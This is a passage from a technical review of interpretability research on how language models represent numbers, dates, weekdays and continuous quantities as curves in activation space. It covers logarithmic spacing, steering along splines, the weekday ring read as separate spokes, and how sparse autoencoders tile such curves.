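| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

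When the line is found with PCA, the spacing between numbers is roughly logarithmic or more compressed, though for Llama 3.1 8B the numbers were barely in order. The spacing is closer to even when the line is fitted using labels, though Mistral's estimate is very uncertain. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes may miss the compression. The results could equally mean that the activations hold several functions of the number, and that fitting to the labels picks out the most evenly spaced one.

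Groups around powers of ten differ mainly in their number of digits, so a model that recorded only the length of a number would also put the groups at equal intervals. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random strings of letters, matched to the numbers in token length. The first component explained much less of the variance for letters than for numbers. But in Pythia and Mistral the strings were still nearly in order along it, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so length could explain a good part of the ordering in those two models.

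Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to settle the dispute with methods from the study of human perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two magnitudes is proportional to their size, so 10 and 12 are as easy to tell apart as 100 and 120. This would be expected if the mind spaced magnitudes logarithmically. Cacioli preregistered his hypotheses and tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, later adding Qwen 2.5 7B. He put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages.

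In Llama's later layers, differences in logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in these distances at their best, while plain differences explained 14 to 32%. Logarithms also fit better in every later layer of Llama and Mistral for numbers, durations and lengths. A bend alone can't explain this, because on an evenly spaced curve whose points get further apart as the numbers do, the rank order of the distances would match the plain differences perfectly. In Llama, the rank correlation was 0.51 to 0.69 for plain differences and 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithms.

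Cacioli argues that both sides are right, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range and a linear probe can therefore read it. How short the range has to be is easy to calculate. If a probe can read only log n, and the numbers are evenly spread, its best R² for n is:

| Range of numbers | Best R² |
|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.992 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.93 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.77 |

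So the argument works for narrow ranges. For wide ones, a linear probe would need further coordinates to score highly on the number itself. The conflict is also smaller than it looks. Cacioli cites Zhu and colleagues for the straight number line, but the probes in Zhu's study predicted the logarithm of each number, and logarithmic spacing would lead us to expect them to succeed.

He also sees no sign of the periodic structure that other researchers found, but his experiment could hardly have detected it. Of the numbers he used above 9, only 15 doesn't end in 0. He also planned to look for waves only if the simpler models fitted badly, and they never did. The logarithmic distances could easily coexist with circles that represent the last digit.

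### Using the magnitude

Cacioli also tested whether the models behave as Weber's law predicts. When asked which of two numbers was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and it did better as the ratio between the numbers grew. He estimates that it needs a difference of about 20% to tell two numbers apart, which is within the human range, though the confidence interval runs from 4 to 36%. Mistral depended more on the absolute difference. Both models were at chance for durations and lengths, despite the logarithmic geometry. This may only be because the questions mixed seconds with hours and metres with kilometres. He didn't run the single-unit test he had planned for this case.

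For the causal test, he trained a linear probe for the logarithm, shifted activations along its direction and measured how far the answers moved. The planned version failed because the models made almost no errors on plain digits, leaving little for the shift to affect, so he repeated it with the harder questions. At layer 5 of Llama, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry is strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. He concludes that Llama compares numbers in the early layers and doesn't use the tidiest geometry.

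The evidence for that is weak. In Mistral, the shift had 2.9 times the effect of random directions in an early layer and 2.3 times in a late one, so the two layers differ little. The probe fitted 26 averages perfectly at every layer, but it had 4,096 weights, so many other directions would have fitted as well. And if the late layers represent the number on a curve, shifting the activation along a straight line may move it off the curve. Cacioli acknowledges that the late layers may use magnitude in a way this test can't detect.

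### Where the curves come from

Logarithmic spacing may reflect how often people write each number. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. Theories of perception predict that a system with limited precision will space common values farther apart, and for frequencies like these the best spacing is close to logarithmic. He didn't train a model on altered frequencies, so the evidence is only correlational.

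In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the curves come from co-occurrence statistics that depend only on the time between two dates, a property that *Convergent Evolution* describes as a translation symmetry. The winding curves for months, years and places appear even in word2vec, a simple method for learning word vectors that long predates today's language models.

A simplified calculation shows how waves follow from distance alone. Suppose the vectors for two times x and y should have the dot product

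K(x, y) = e^(−|x−y|/ℓ)

so that times further apart than about ℓ have little to do with each other. To approximate K with few dimensions, the best coordinates are the functions φ with the largest λ in

∫ K(x, y) φ(y) dy = λ φ(x)

Now differentiate both sides twice with respect to x. Away from x = y, this multiplies K by 1/ℓ², and the sharp peak of K at x = y adds a term −2φ(x)/ℓ. The result is

φ″ = −ω²φ, with ω² = 2/(ℓλ) − 1/ℓ²

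The solutions are sines and cosines. Solving for λ gives 2ℓ/(1 + ℓ²ω²), which is largest for the slowest waves, so a model with few dimensions keeps those first. Each coordinate has size √λ, which shrinks in proportion to 1/ω for fast waves.

On a closed calendar, the waves must make a whole number of turns, and the first pair forms a circle. A range of years has two free ends, so its slowest sine wave can make less than one turn, and ℓ determines how much less. For a range of a century, if ℓ is a century, that wave covers about 210°, and a linear probe using it alone reaches an R² of 0.97. If ℓ is ten years, the wave covers about 304° and the R² is 0.83, though adding faster waves raises it. The same statistics that bend the curve therefore leave it open enough for a linear probe to read the year.

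The symmetry is only approximate in real text. People write more about recent years, and in GPT-2 those years lie further apart. If the co-occurrence of two numbers depended on their ratio, the same calculation would apply to their logarithms and give a curve with logarithmic spacing, though none of these studies tests that.

### Compression or computation

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested the co-occurrence account on data where they knew every feature. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained a small network to compress each of these word lists into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and PCA on the twelve month entries of the raw lists already gives a circle. A network with 1,000 dimensions learned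 the same circle.

Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between features, usually seen as noise that a network should keep small, can help when the features occur together. "Christmas" lies near "December" on the circle, so a passage that contains "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel. This arrangement also needs smaller weights, so a penalty on large weights during training favours it. In this setting the circle saves space, and it fades as the network gets more dimensions, until the months are almost at right angles to each other.

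Other curves and maps appear without any such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a second network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network still learned a map because it needed the cities' coordinates for the task. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that hold the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing just those directions lowered it to 22%.

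Either process could have produced the map in Llama 2. Texts mention Lyon with Marseille more often than with Osaka, which would be enough for a rough map. A more exact map might help the model predict text about journeys and borders. An R² of 0.91 is compatible with both processes. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape follows the co-occurrence statistics, but they leave testing this on real language models to future work.

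## Moving along the curve: weekdays, beliefs about numbers and the points in between

Researchers can draw a smooth curve through any set of points. When they plot a ring through the average activations for the seven weekdays, their software fills in the stretch between Monday and Tuesday, and the model may never use that stretch. This matters to anyone who wants to change a quantity by moving an activation along the curve, or to read values between the labelled ones.

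### The weekday circle

The question goes back to Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders to find the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, without labels for days. An autoencoder does better with many directions spread over the circle's plane than with a few at right angles, because it would need two of those at most points and training penalises active entries. Neighbouring directions are similar, so Engels and colleagues grouped each autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes.

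In GPT-2, the weekdays lie in order around a circle in one group, and the months and the years of the twentieth century form circles in others. Circles for days and months also appear in Mistral. Strictly speaking, these shapes are cones, because the largest principal component measures how strongly the feature is active and sets the circle's radius. The GPT-2 circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a score for how hard a group is to split into separate features.

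Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" test whether models use the circles. Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

They then edited the starting day in the model's activations. They fitted a linear map from the five largest principal components of the activations on the day's token to the points (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)), where a is the number of the day. To change Monday into Thursday, they set the two circle coordinates to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a Thursday prompt, and usually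 more than copying only the five components.

In a further test on Mistral, they moved the activation to 100 different angles, at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. Which day Mistral gave depended on the angle. The test doesn't show whether small changes in the angle matter, because a model that divided the plane into seven slices would give the same result. The addition also doesn't have to happen on the circle, since Feucht and colleagues later showed that Llama adds the days as ordinary numbers and converts the sum into a weekday.

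The weekday activations cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between, so Engels and colleagues tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday. Olah had suggested a similar example, "midnight on Tuesday", as evidence for a continuous representation. But the shift was only observed in a plot, which doesn't show that Mistral uses it.

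### Fifty steps from one day to another

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested the effect of moving an activation through the space between the days. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and saved the activation on the last token at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, kept 64 principal components, and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the averages.

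They did the same with the model's outputs. They grouped the outputs by right answer, averaged each group's probabilities for the seven days and for all other tokens combined, and drew a spline through the averages. They used the square roots of the probabilities to make straight-line distances meaningful. The outputs also form a ring, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to the days on either side of its answer.

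To steer from one day to another, Wurgaft and colleagues placed the activation at 50 points along a path between the average activations for the two days, then averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped from Monday to Thursday with little probability on the days in between, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, some unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day.

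They measured agreement with the model's normal behaviour by comparing each steered output p with the nearest point q on the output curve, using the distance

d(p, q) = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when the two are the same. Adding up the 50 distances gives the disagreement scores in the table. The correlations compare distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, with distances along the output curve.

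| Task | Values | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Disagreement, along the curve | Disagreement, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations along the curve are weaker evidence than they seem. Distance along either curve grows with the number of steps between two values, so the correlation is near 1 whenever both curves place the values in the same order with fairly even spacing.

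The disagreement scores are more informative. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from one that is all Monday. Fewer than three such outputs out of 50 would therefore produce the straight path's score of 0.93 for weekdays, as expected if the model switches suddenly from one day to the other. For ages, the average distance is 0.27 per step, so steering along the straight path gives strange outputs for much of the way.

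Part of the difference may come from how much of the activation each method replaces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path. Straight steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the activation curve. For weekdays, the path it found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

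### Why straight steering jumps

A straight path between two days on a flat circle wouldn't have to skip the days in between. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced and each day's logit is proportional to the dot product of the activation with that day's direction. Suppose also that the logits are scaled so that the point for Monday gives Monday a probability of 91%. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is close to the centre but on the side of Tuesday and Wednesday. These two days would each get 36%, and Monday and Thursday 11% each.

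The jump therefore suggests that the days at layer 28 spread over more than two dimensions, since seven points can span up to six. If each day had a separate direction, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday would support those two days equally and Tuesday not at all. That would make sense so close to the output, where the model has to produce one of seven separate tokens.

### Shortest paths without labels

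Fitting the spline requires labelling every activation and deciding whether the curve closes. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoid both in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They train a small network to map activations to coordinates in which two activations are far apart if the model's outputs for them differ a lot. They then steer along the shortest path under this distance. They still have to list the possible answers, such as the seven day names.

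This method gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability at the end of the path as a spline and a straight line did. Its disagreement score was 12 times better for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months, but worse for letters and ages. The weekday data contained only 49 different questions. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that part of the method's advantage in reaching the target comes from replacing the whole activation, while the spline and the straight line changed only 64 components. They claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned from clustered data, not that a true one exists.

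### A belief about a number sequence

*The Shape of Beliefs* offers a better test of whether the points in between matter, because the mean of a number sequence can vary continuously, while a weekday has only seven possible values. It gives Llama-3.2-1B a comma-separated list of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution. So the model has estimated both the mean and the spread, and researchers can check these estimates against the true values.

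The activations on the commas vary with the estimates of both the mean and the standard deviation. As the mean goes from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations trace a smooth, strongly bent curve. As the standard deviation goes from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500, they trace another curve at right angles to the first. Starting from a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, adding the separate shifts for a new mean and a new standard deviation doesn't match the actual activations for that combination.

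The researchers steered the mean from 300 to 500 by moving last-layer activations halfway along the straight line from the average activation for 300 to the average activation for 700. The output then had the right mean but much too large a spread. When they instead followed a spline through the average activations for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

If the logits depended linearly on the activation, the logits at the halfway point would be the average of those at the two ends. For two exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and the same spread, that average gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. So the widening must come from the normalisation before the output, or from the model's outputs not being exactly normal, for example in how much probability they give to numbers far from the mean.

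Llama doesn't always follow the curve. In another experiment, the numbers had a mean of 300 for the first 1,000 entries and then switched to a mean of 700. The output's mean moved quickly to the new value, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations left the curve for a region of wide distributions and came back near 700. This is reasonable, because a sudden run of numbers around 700 is evidence that something has changed, not that the mean is 500. After several such switches, the model moved faster and more directly.

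### Linear field probes

*The Shape of Beliefs* reads such an estimate with a linear field probe, the family of local probes described earlier, whose weights change smoothly from one value to the next. The paper trains a classification probe for nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probe identifies the right mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at layer 15. The similarity between two rows of weights falls smoothly as their means move apart.

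Suppose we interpolate between two of these probes, the rows for 300 and 400, which both have length 1 and point 60° apart. Their average has length 0.87, and dividing it by 0.87 gives a row of length 1 for 350. An activation that scores 2.0 on both original rows scores 2.3 on the new one, so 350 gets the highest score. An activation that scores 3.0 on the row for 300 and 1.5 on the row for 400 scores 2.6 on the new one, so 300 gets the highest score. This wouldn't work for unrelated classes, because an average of the rows for "cat" and "horse" doesn't detect any animal in particular.

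A probe that separates a mean of 300 from one of 350 gets worse at separating higher pairs. The paper takes this as a sign of curvature, but the probe's threshold lies near 325, so it would put both 400 and 450 on the high side even if the means lay on a straight line.

Rows that turn smoothly don't prove that the activations bend, either. Suppose the activation is (y, 1), which traces a straight line as y varies. The rows (m, −m²/2) then give the highest score to the value m nearest to y, and they point in different directions for different m. Averaging the rows for 3 and 4 gives (3.5, −6.25), which is close to the correct row for 3.5, (3.5, −6.125). So interpolation shows that the values have a regular order. The evidence for a bend comes from the activations and the steering. The paper similarly distinguishes between where activations lie and which directions separate them.

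Steering with the probes showed the same contrast as steering with averages. Moving along the difference between the rows for 700 and 300 distorted the output. Following a smooth path through all the rows raised the mean without changing the spread, but only between about 300 and 500.

### Seven spokes

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) is the most direct challenge to the continuous reading. It builds the weekday ring as Wurgaft and colleagues did, with a spline through seven averages, and tests the parts of the curve between the days. Most of its results are for Llama-3.1-8B, but it also covers Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

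Earlier research had found that small changes to a typical activation often have little effect on later layers, while changes to an unusual one have more. If the model uses only seven points on the ring, later layers should be least sensitive to changes at those points. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the layer 2 activation on the day's token around the ring in equal steps and measured the activation on the full stop at layer 28. The full stop's activation hardly changed while the day's activation was near one of the seven days, but changed quickly in between.

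The table shows how much more sensitive the later activation is to changes made between the days than to changes made at the days. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the change | Llama | Mistral | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

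The effect is large for movements along the ring in Llama and Mistral, small for other movements, and weak in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, the areas of low sensitivity also stretch inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

The seven day names in the vocabulary explain some of this pattern. When Gupta and colleagues removed those names from the output, it became weaker but didn't disappear. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity is a reliable sign of a typical activation.

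### Time of day

If the ring represented time continuously, Monday morning and Monday evening would lie on either side of Monday. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", using different clock hours. The largest principal component followed the hour, and the weekday ring lay in the next two components. The main direction for the hour was nearly perpendicular to the plane of the ring, at 88°, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

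They did find the small shifts that Engels and colleagues saw, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. The largest shift was 6.3°. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, so if the ring worked like a weekly clock, the shifts would have to exceed 20° in each direction. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size as the hours did.

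The causal test gives stronger evidence. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation on "Wednesday" up to halfway towards Tuesday or Thursday changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction from early to late, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So Llama represents the time of day on the weekday's token and uses it, but not along the ring.

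### Uncertainty and ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the space between two days also represents uncertainty about which day is right. They wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves.", varied how strongly they favoured one day, and read the activation on the full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The angle to the nearest day hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of activations were in line with that day instead.

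This result is clearest for non-neighbouring days, where the continuous account is least plausible. If a model is unsure between Monday and Wednesday, there is no reason to expect its activation to lie at Tuesday. A point in the middle would make more sense between Monday and Tuesday, but the test provides little evidence about neighbouring days because their directions are so close that the two groups of activations don't separate cleanly.

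For natural text, they took 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third to find the plane of the ring and the rest for the test. In that plane, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so ordinary text appears at first to fill the gaps between days.

To find the cause, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. The context shifted all seven days together, usually without rotating them. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven separate groups. Reading the angle from a single activation can therefore be misleading, because a shift caused by the context can look like movement around the ring.

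This test is limited because every excerpt ends in the name of a day, so the last token itself identifies the day. Points in between would be more likely where the model has to infer the day from indirect clues. The test shows that context doesn't move a named day to a point between two days, but a model could still represent an intermediate state elsewhere.

### What remains of the steering results

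The smooth steering of Wurgaft and colleagues and the staircase of Gupta and colleagues come from different places in the same model. When Llama answers a question about weekdays, changing the activation on the starting day's token works about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and stops working by layer 22. Changing the activation on the last token has no effect until layer 18 and works 83% of the time by layer 31. So the activation on the last token at layer 28 represents the answer Llama is about to give, not the day in the question. On the same questions, steering the starting day's token at layer 2 produced the staircase again.

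Close to the output, steering along any spline should produce smooth changes. If each of the seven days had its own direction, with no circle, and the logits depended linearly on the activation, a smooth curve through the seven points would still shift probability gradually from each day to the next. This would be true even if the curve followed alphabetical order, from Friday to Monday to Saturday and so on.

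A high agreement score doesn't show that the intermediate outputs are natural, because the output curve is also an interpolation. For weekdays, only seven points on the curve are averages of real outputs, although Wurgaft and colleagues describe it as a path through the model's natural outputs. An output that gives Monday and Tuesday 50% each scores well if it lies on the spline between them, even if the model never produces it without steering.

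To move an answer through the values in between, one still has to pass near the averages for those values, which a straight line misses. This is true whether the days are seven separate states or points on a continuous ring. The patching results of Engels and colleagues also still hold, because the patching moved the activation from one day to another and didn't depend on the space in between. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days it is.

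Because the weekdays are separate states, a linear probe's success in reading them as 0 to 6 shows only that the days are distinct, not that the model has put them in order. If the seven averages span six dimensions, the probe can fit 0 to 6 perfectly, but it fails the earlier control because it fits seven random numbers just as well. Within the plane of the circle alone, the best R² for 0 to 6 is 0.66.

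### Continuity for numbers and counts

Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are especially likely to show separate states, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later research. Whole numbers are also separate, but there are enough of them to test whether the positions of some can be predicted from the positions of others. Numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out of their slow circle landed roughly where its other points predicted, and sinusoidal probes can read numbers that were missing from their training data.

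This shows a regular arrangement, but not that every point on the curve has a meaning. Adding 41 and 35 never requires a model to represent 41.5, and the rotations in the Clock algorithm work equally well on separate points, as long as they are regularly spaced.

The character count is probably closer to a continuous quantity in practice, even though it only takes whole values. Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's line breaks by replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another, which tests only the labelled points. But Haiku's estimate of the count is typically off by about 5 characters, so activations for real tokens must fall between the averages for neighbouring counts all the time. The attention heads that read these activations must therefore work for the points in between as well.

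The mean of a number sequence is the strongest case of a continuous quantity in a language model, because the points between the labelled means correspond to possible beliefs. A sequence can as easily have a mean of 325 as 300, and steering along the spline gave outputs close to what such sequences would produce. However, the researchers steered at the last layer, where smooth changes in the output are easiest to get. A more direct test would compare the spline with activations from real sequences whose means lie between the labelled ones.

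Wurgaft and colleagues give one example where the quantity really is continuous, though not in a language model. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car drives through a valley. When they moved the network's activation along a curve for the car's position, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they moved the activation along a straight path instead, the car became blurred and then jumped. The near-perfect correlation they report for this network is weaker evidence than the frames, because they calculated the network's "output" probabilities from distances between activations.

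The sensitivity test would be a useful next step for all these quantities, especially in early layers. For the character count, a separate state for every value would produce 150 dips in sensitivity along the curve. If Haiku treats the count as continuous, sensitivity should not dip at the whole numbers.

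## Finding curves without labels: sparse autoencoders and feature families

Researchers found most of the curves described so far by naming a quantity and labeling text with its values. They could do this for numbers, dates and character counts, but a model may track quantities that nobody has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, and researchers used one to find GPT-2's weekday circle. But an SAE gives a list of separate directions, so someone still has to notice that several of them belong to the same curve.

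### Eight directions on a circle

Suppose a quantity lies on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has eight directions for it, 45° apart. If only one direction can be active at a time, the best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto the nearest direction. The error is zero for points on a direction and largest halfway between two, where it is sin 22.5°, or about 0.38.

If two neighbouring directions can be active together, they can reconstruct every point between them exactly. For a point at an angle φ from the first direction, their strengths are

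sin(45° − φ) / sin 45° and sin φ / sin 45°

A point halfway between the two directions has a strength of 0.54 on each, for a total of 1.08, compared with 1 for a point on a direction. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on this total, so adding directions still lowers the penalty when the reconstruction error is already zero.

| Directions | Largest error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Average total strength, two active |
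|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

Interpretability researchers say that SAE directions tile a curve when they cover it together, each active over its own stretch. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with different numbers of directions on data lying on a circle. Adding directions kept lowering the training loss slightly until there were dozens of them.

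### Whether larger dictionaries waste directions on curves

A small reduction in loss on a common curve can outweigh large reductions on rare features. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 times the total strength. Going from 8 to 24 directions on the circle then lowers the loss by about 0.005 each time the circle is active. A new direction for a missing feature of length 1 lowers it by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. If the circle is active on every token, the 16 extra directions lower the average loss as much as 16 new features that each occur once in about 3,000 tokens. Training would therefore favour finer tiling over features rarer than that.

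Michaud and colleagues turned this trade-off into a model of how SAEs grow. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when the SAE gives it n directions. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation with one common curve and otherwise ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

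Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the features. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured a β of about 0.05, which is low enough for this to happen. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, from 0.5 to 2, adding directions stopped improving the SAEs after about two per dimension, or four for a circle.

The encoder's threshold probably explains this. A direction that fires only over a short stretch of the curve needs a threshold, but a fixed threshold widens that stretch for strong activations and can stop the direction from firing at all for weak ones. Four directions, pointing both ways along two axes, need no threshold and can reconstruct every point at any strength. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case because the weekday shapes that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 were cones,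 along which strength varies.

The paper also tries to estimate α from the activation frequencies of directions in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. These frequencies fall with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, from which the paper infers an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But it defines the exponent as −(1+α), which would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. The paper warns that tiling could distort these frequencies.

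Heavy tiling should leave many directions with an almost identical neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired in over 250 million tokens. Near-identical neighbours were more common in the image model Inception-v1, but they could be duplicates.

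This check detects only extreme tiling, because evenly spaced directions around a circle exceed a similarity of 0.97 with their neighbours only when there are at least 26 of them. With eight directions, the similarity is 0.71. The paper leaves open whether real SAEs waste capacity on curves. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten features cover the character-count curve, which lies in six dimensions, and dictionaries of different sizes divide it in much the same way, which is some evidence that SAEs don't waste capacity on curves.

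### How SAEs divide up known concepts

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied tiling in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geography, weekday, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a curve:

| Regime | Directions used | Which ones fire together |
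|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as the embedding dimension | all of them, at every point |
| Shattering | many | hardly any |
| Dilution | many | overlapping groups, which change along the curve |

Capture is the tidiest because the same few directions work as coordinate axes for the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues prove that a curve lying in k dimensions is captured when the dictionary contains k directions that span exactly those dimensions and any two directions in the dictionary have a similarity below 1/(2k − 1). An accurate reconstruction then has to use those k directions almost exclusively. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. If eight directions tile a circle, the similarity between neighbors is clearly above 1/3.

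The proof replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search for the best directions. This matters because an SAE can't use negative strengths, so two directions can represent only points in the wedge between them. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three directions, and an SAE that uses more than k directions isn't necessarily performing badly.

To measure capture, the researchers pick directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that explains the most remaining variance of the concept. They then rebuild the activations from only these directions and calculate R². Under capture, this restricted R² should be close to 1 once the number of directions reaches the embedding dimension.

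They first tested the measure on artificial data, where each observation combined four shapes from a set of 48, such as circles, spheres and helices. They varied the number of directions the SAE could use at once from 3 to 25. The restricted R² peaked at about four directions and fell on either side. Four such shapes need about ten dimensions on average, so the SAE could not have fully captured them at that peak. The drop above four suggests that allowing more active directions can make the representation of a curve less compact.

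For Llama, they trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each. The restricted R² kept rising well past the embedding dimension before levelling off, which they interpret as dilution. They averaged this result over concepts and designs, so it doesn't show which design is best. In their weekday plots, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest directions, separate the days by angle, while SAEs with a penalty on total strength separate them with straight boundaries.

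For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. This resembles the fast and slow circles for numbers, although here the researchers didn't have to specify any periods.

Individual directions varied a lot between SAEs, but for any one concept, each SAE's combined activity gave very similar coordinates. Two SAEs can therefore recover much the same curve even when they seem to find different features in the model.

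The paper also considers dictionaries made of points instead of directions. These dictionaries reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of nearby points, and they could follow a curve closely if the activation encoded nothing else. But if an activation encodes both a weekday and a temperature, each point represents a combination, such as a cold Monday, and no subset of the points traces the weekdays alone.

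Bhalla and colleagues recommend interpreting groups of directions rather than single ones and developing new methods that look for curves and surfaces from the start. They describe grouping an SAE's directions afterwards as a workaround.

### Grouping features that fire together

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping directions with high cosine similarity. This method can fail because directions that cover distant parts of a curve needn't be similar. On the circle with eight directions, those two steps apart are at right angles, so they are grouped together only through the neighbours between them. Under capture, all the directions in a group may be at right angles to each other.

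Bhalla and colleagues instead group directions by when they fire. They set sᵢ to 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often direction i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link that remains between directions i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to. Both signs are informative, since directions on opposite sides of a circle never fire together, so the method ignores the sign and looks for groups with strong couplings. It then checks that a few principal components explain most of each group's variance.

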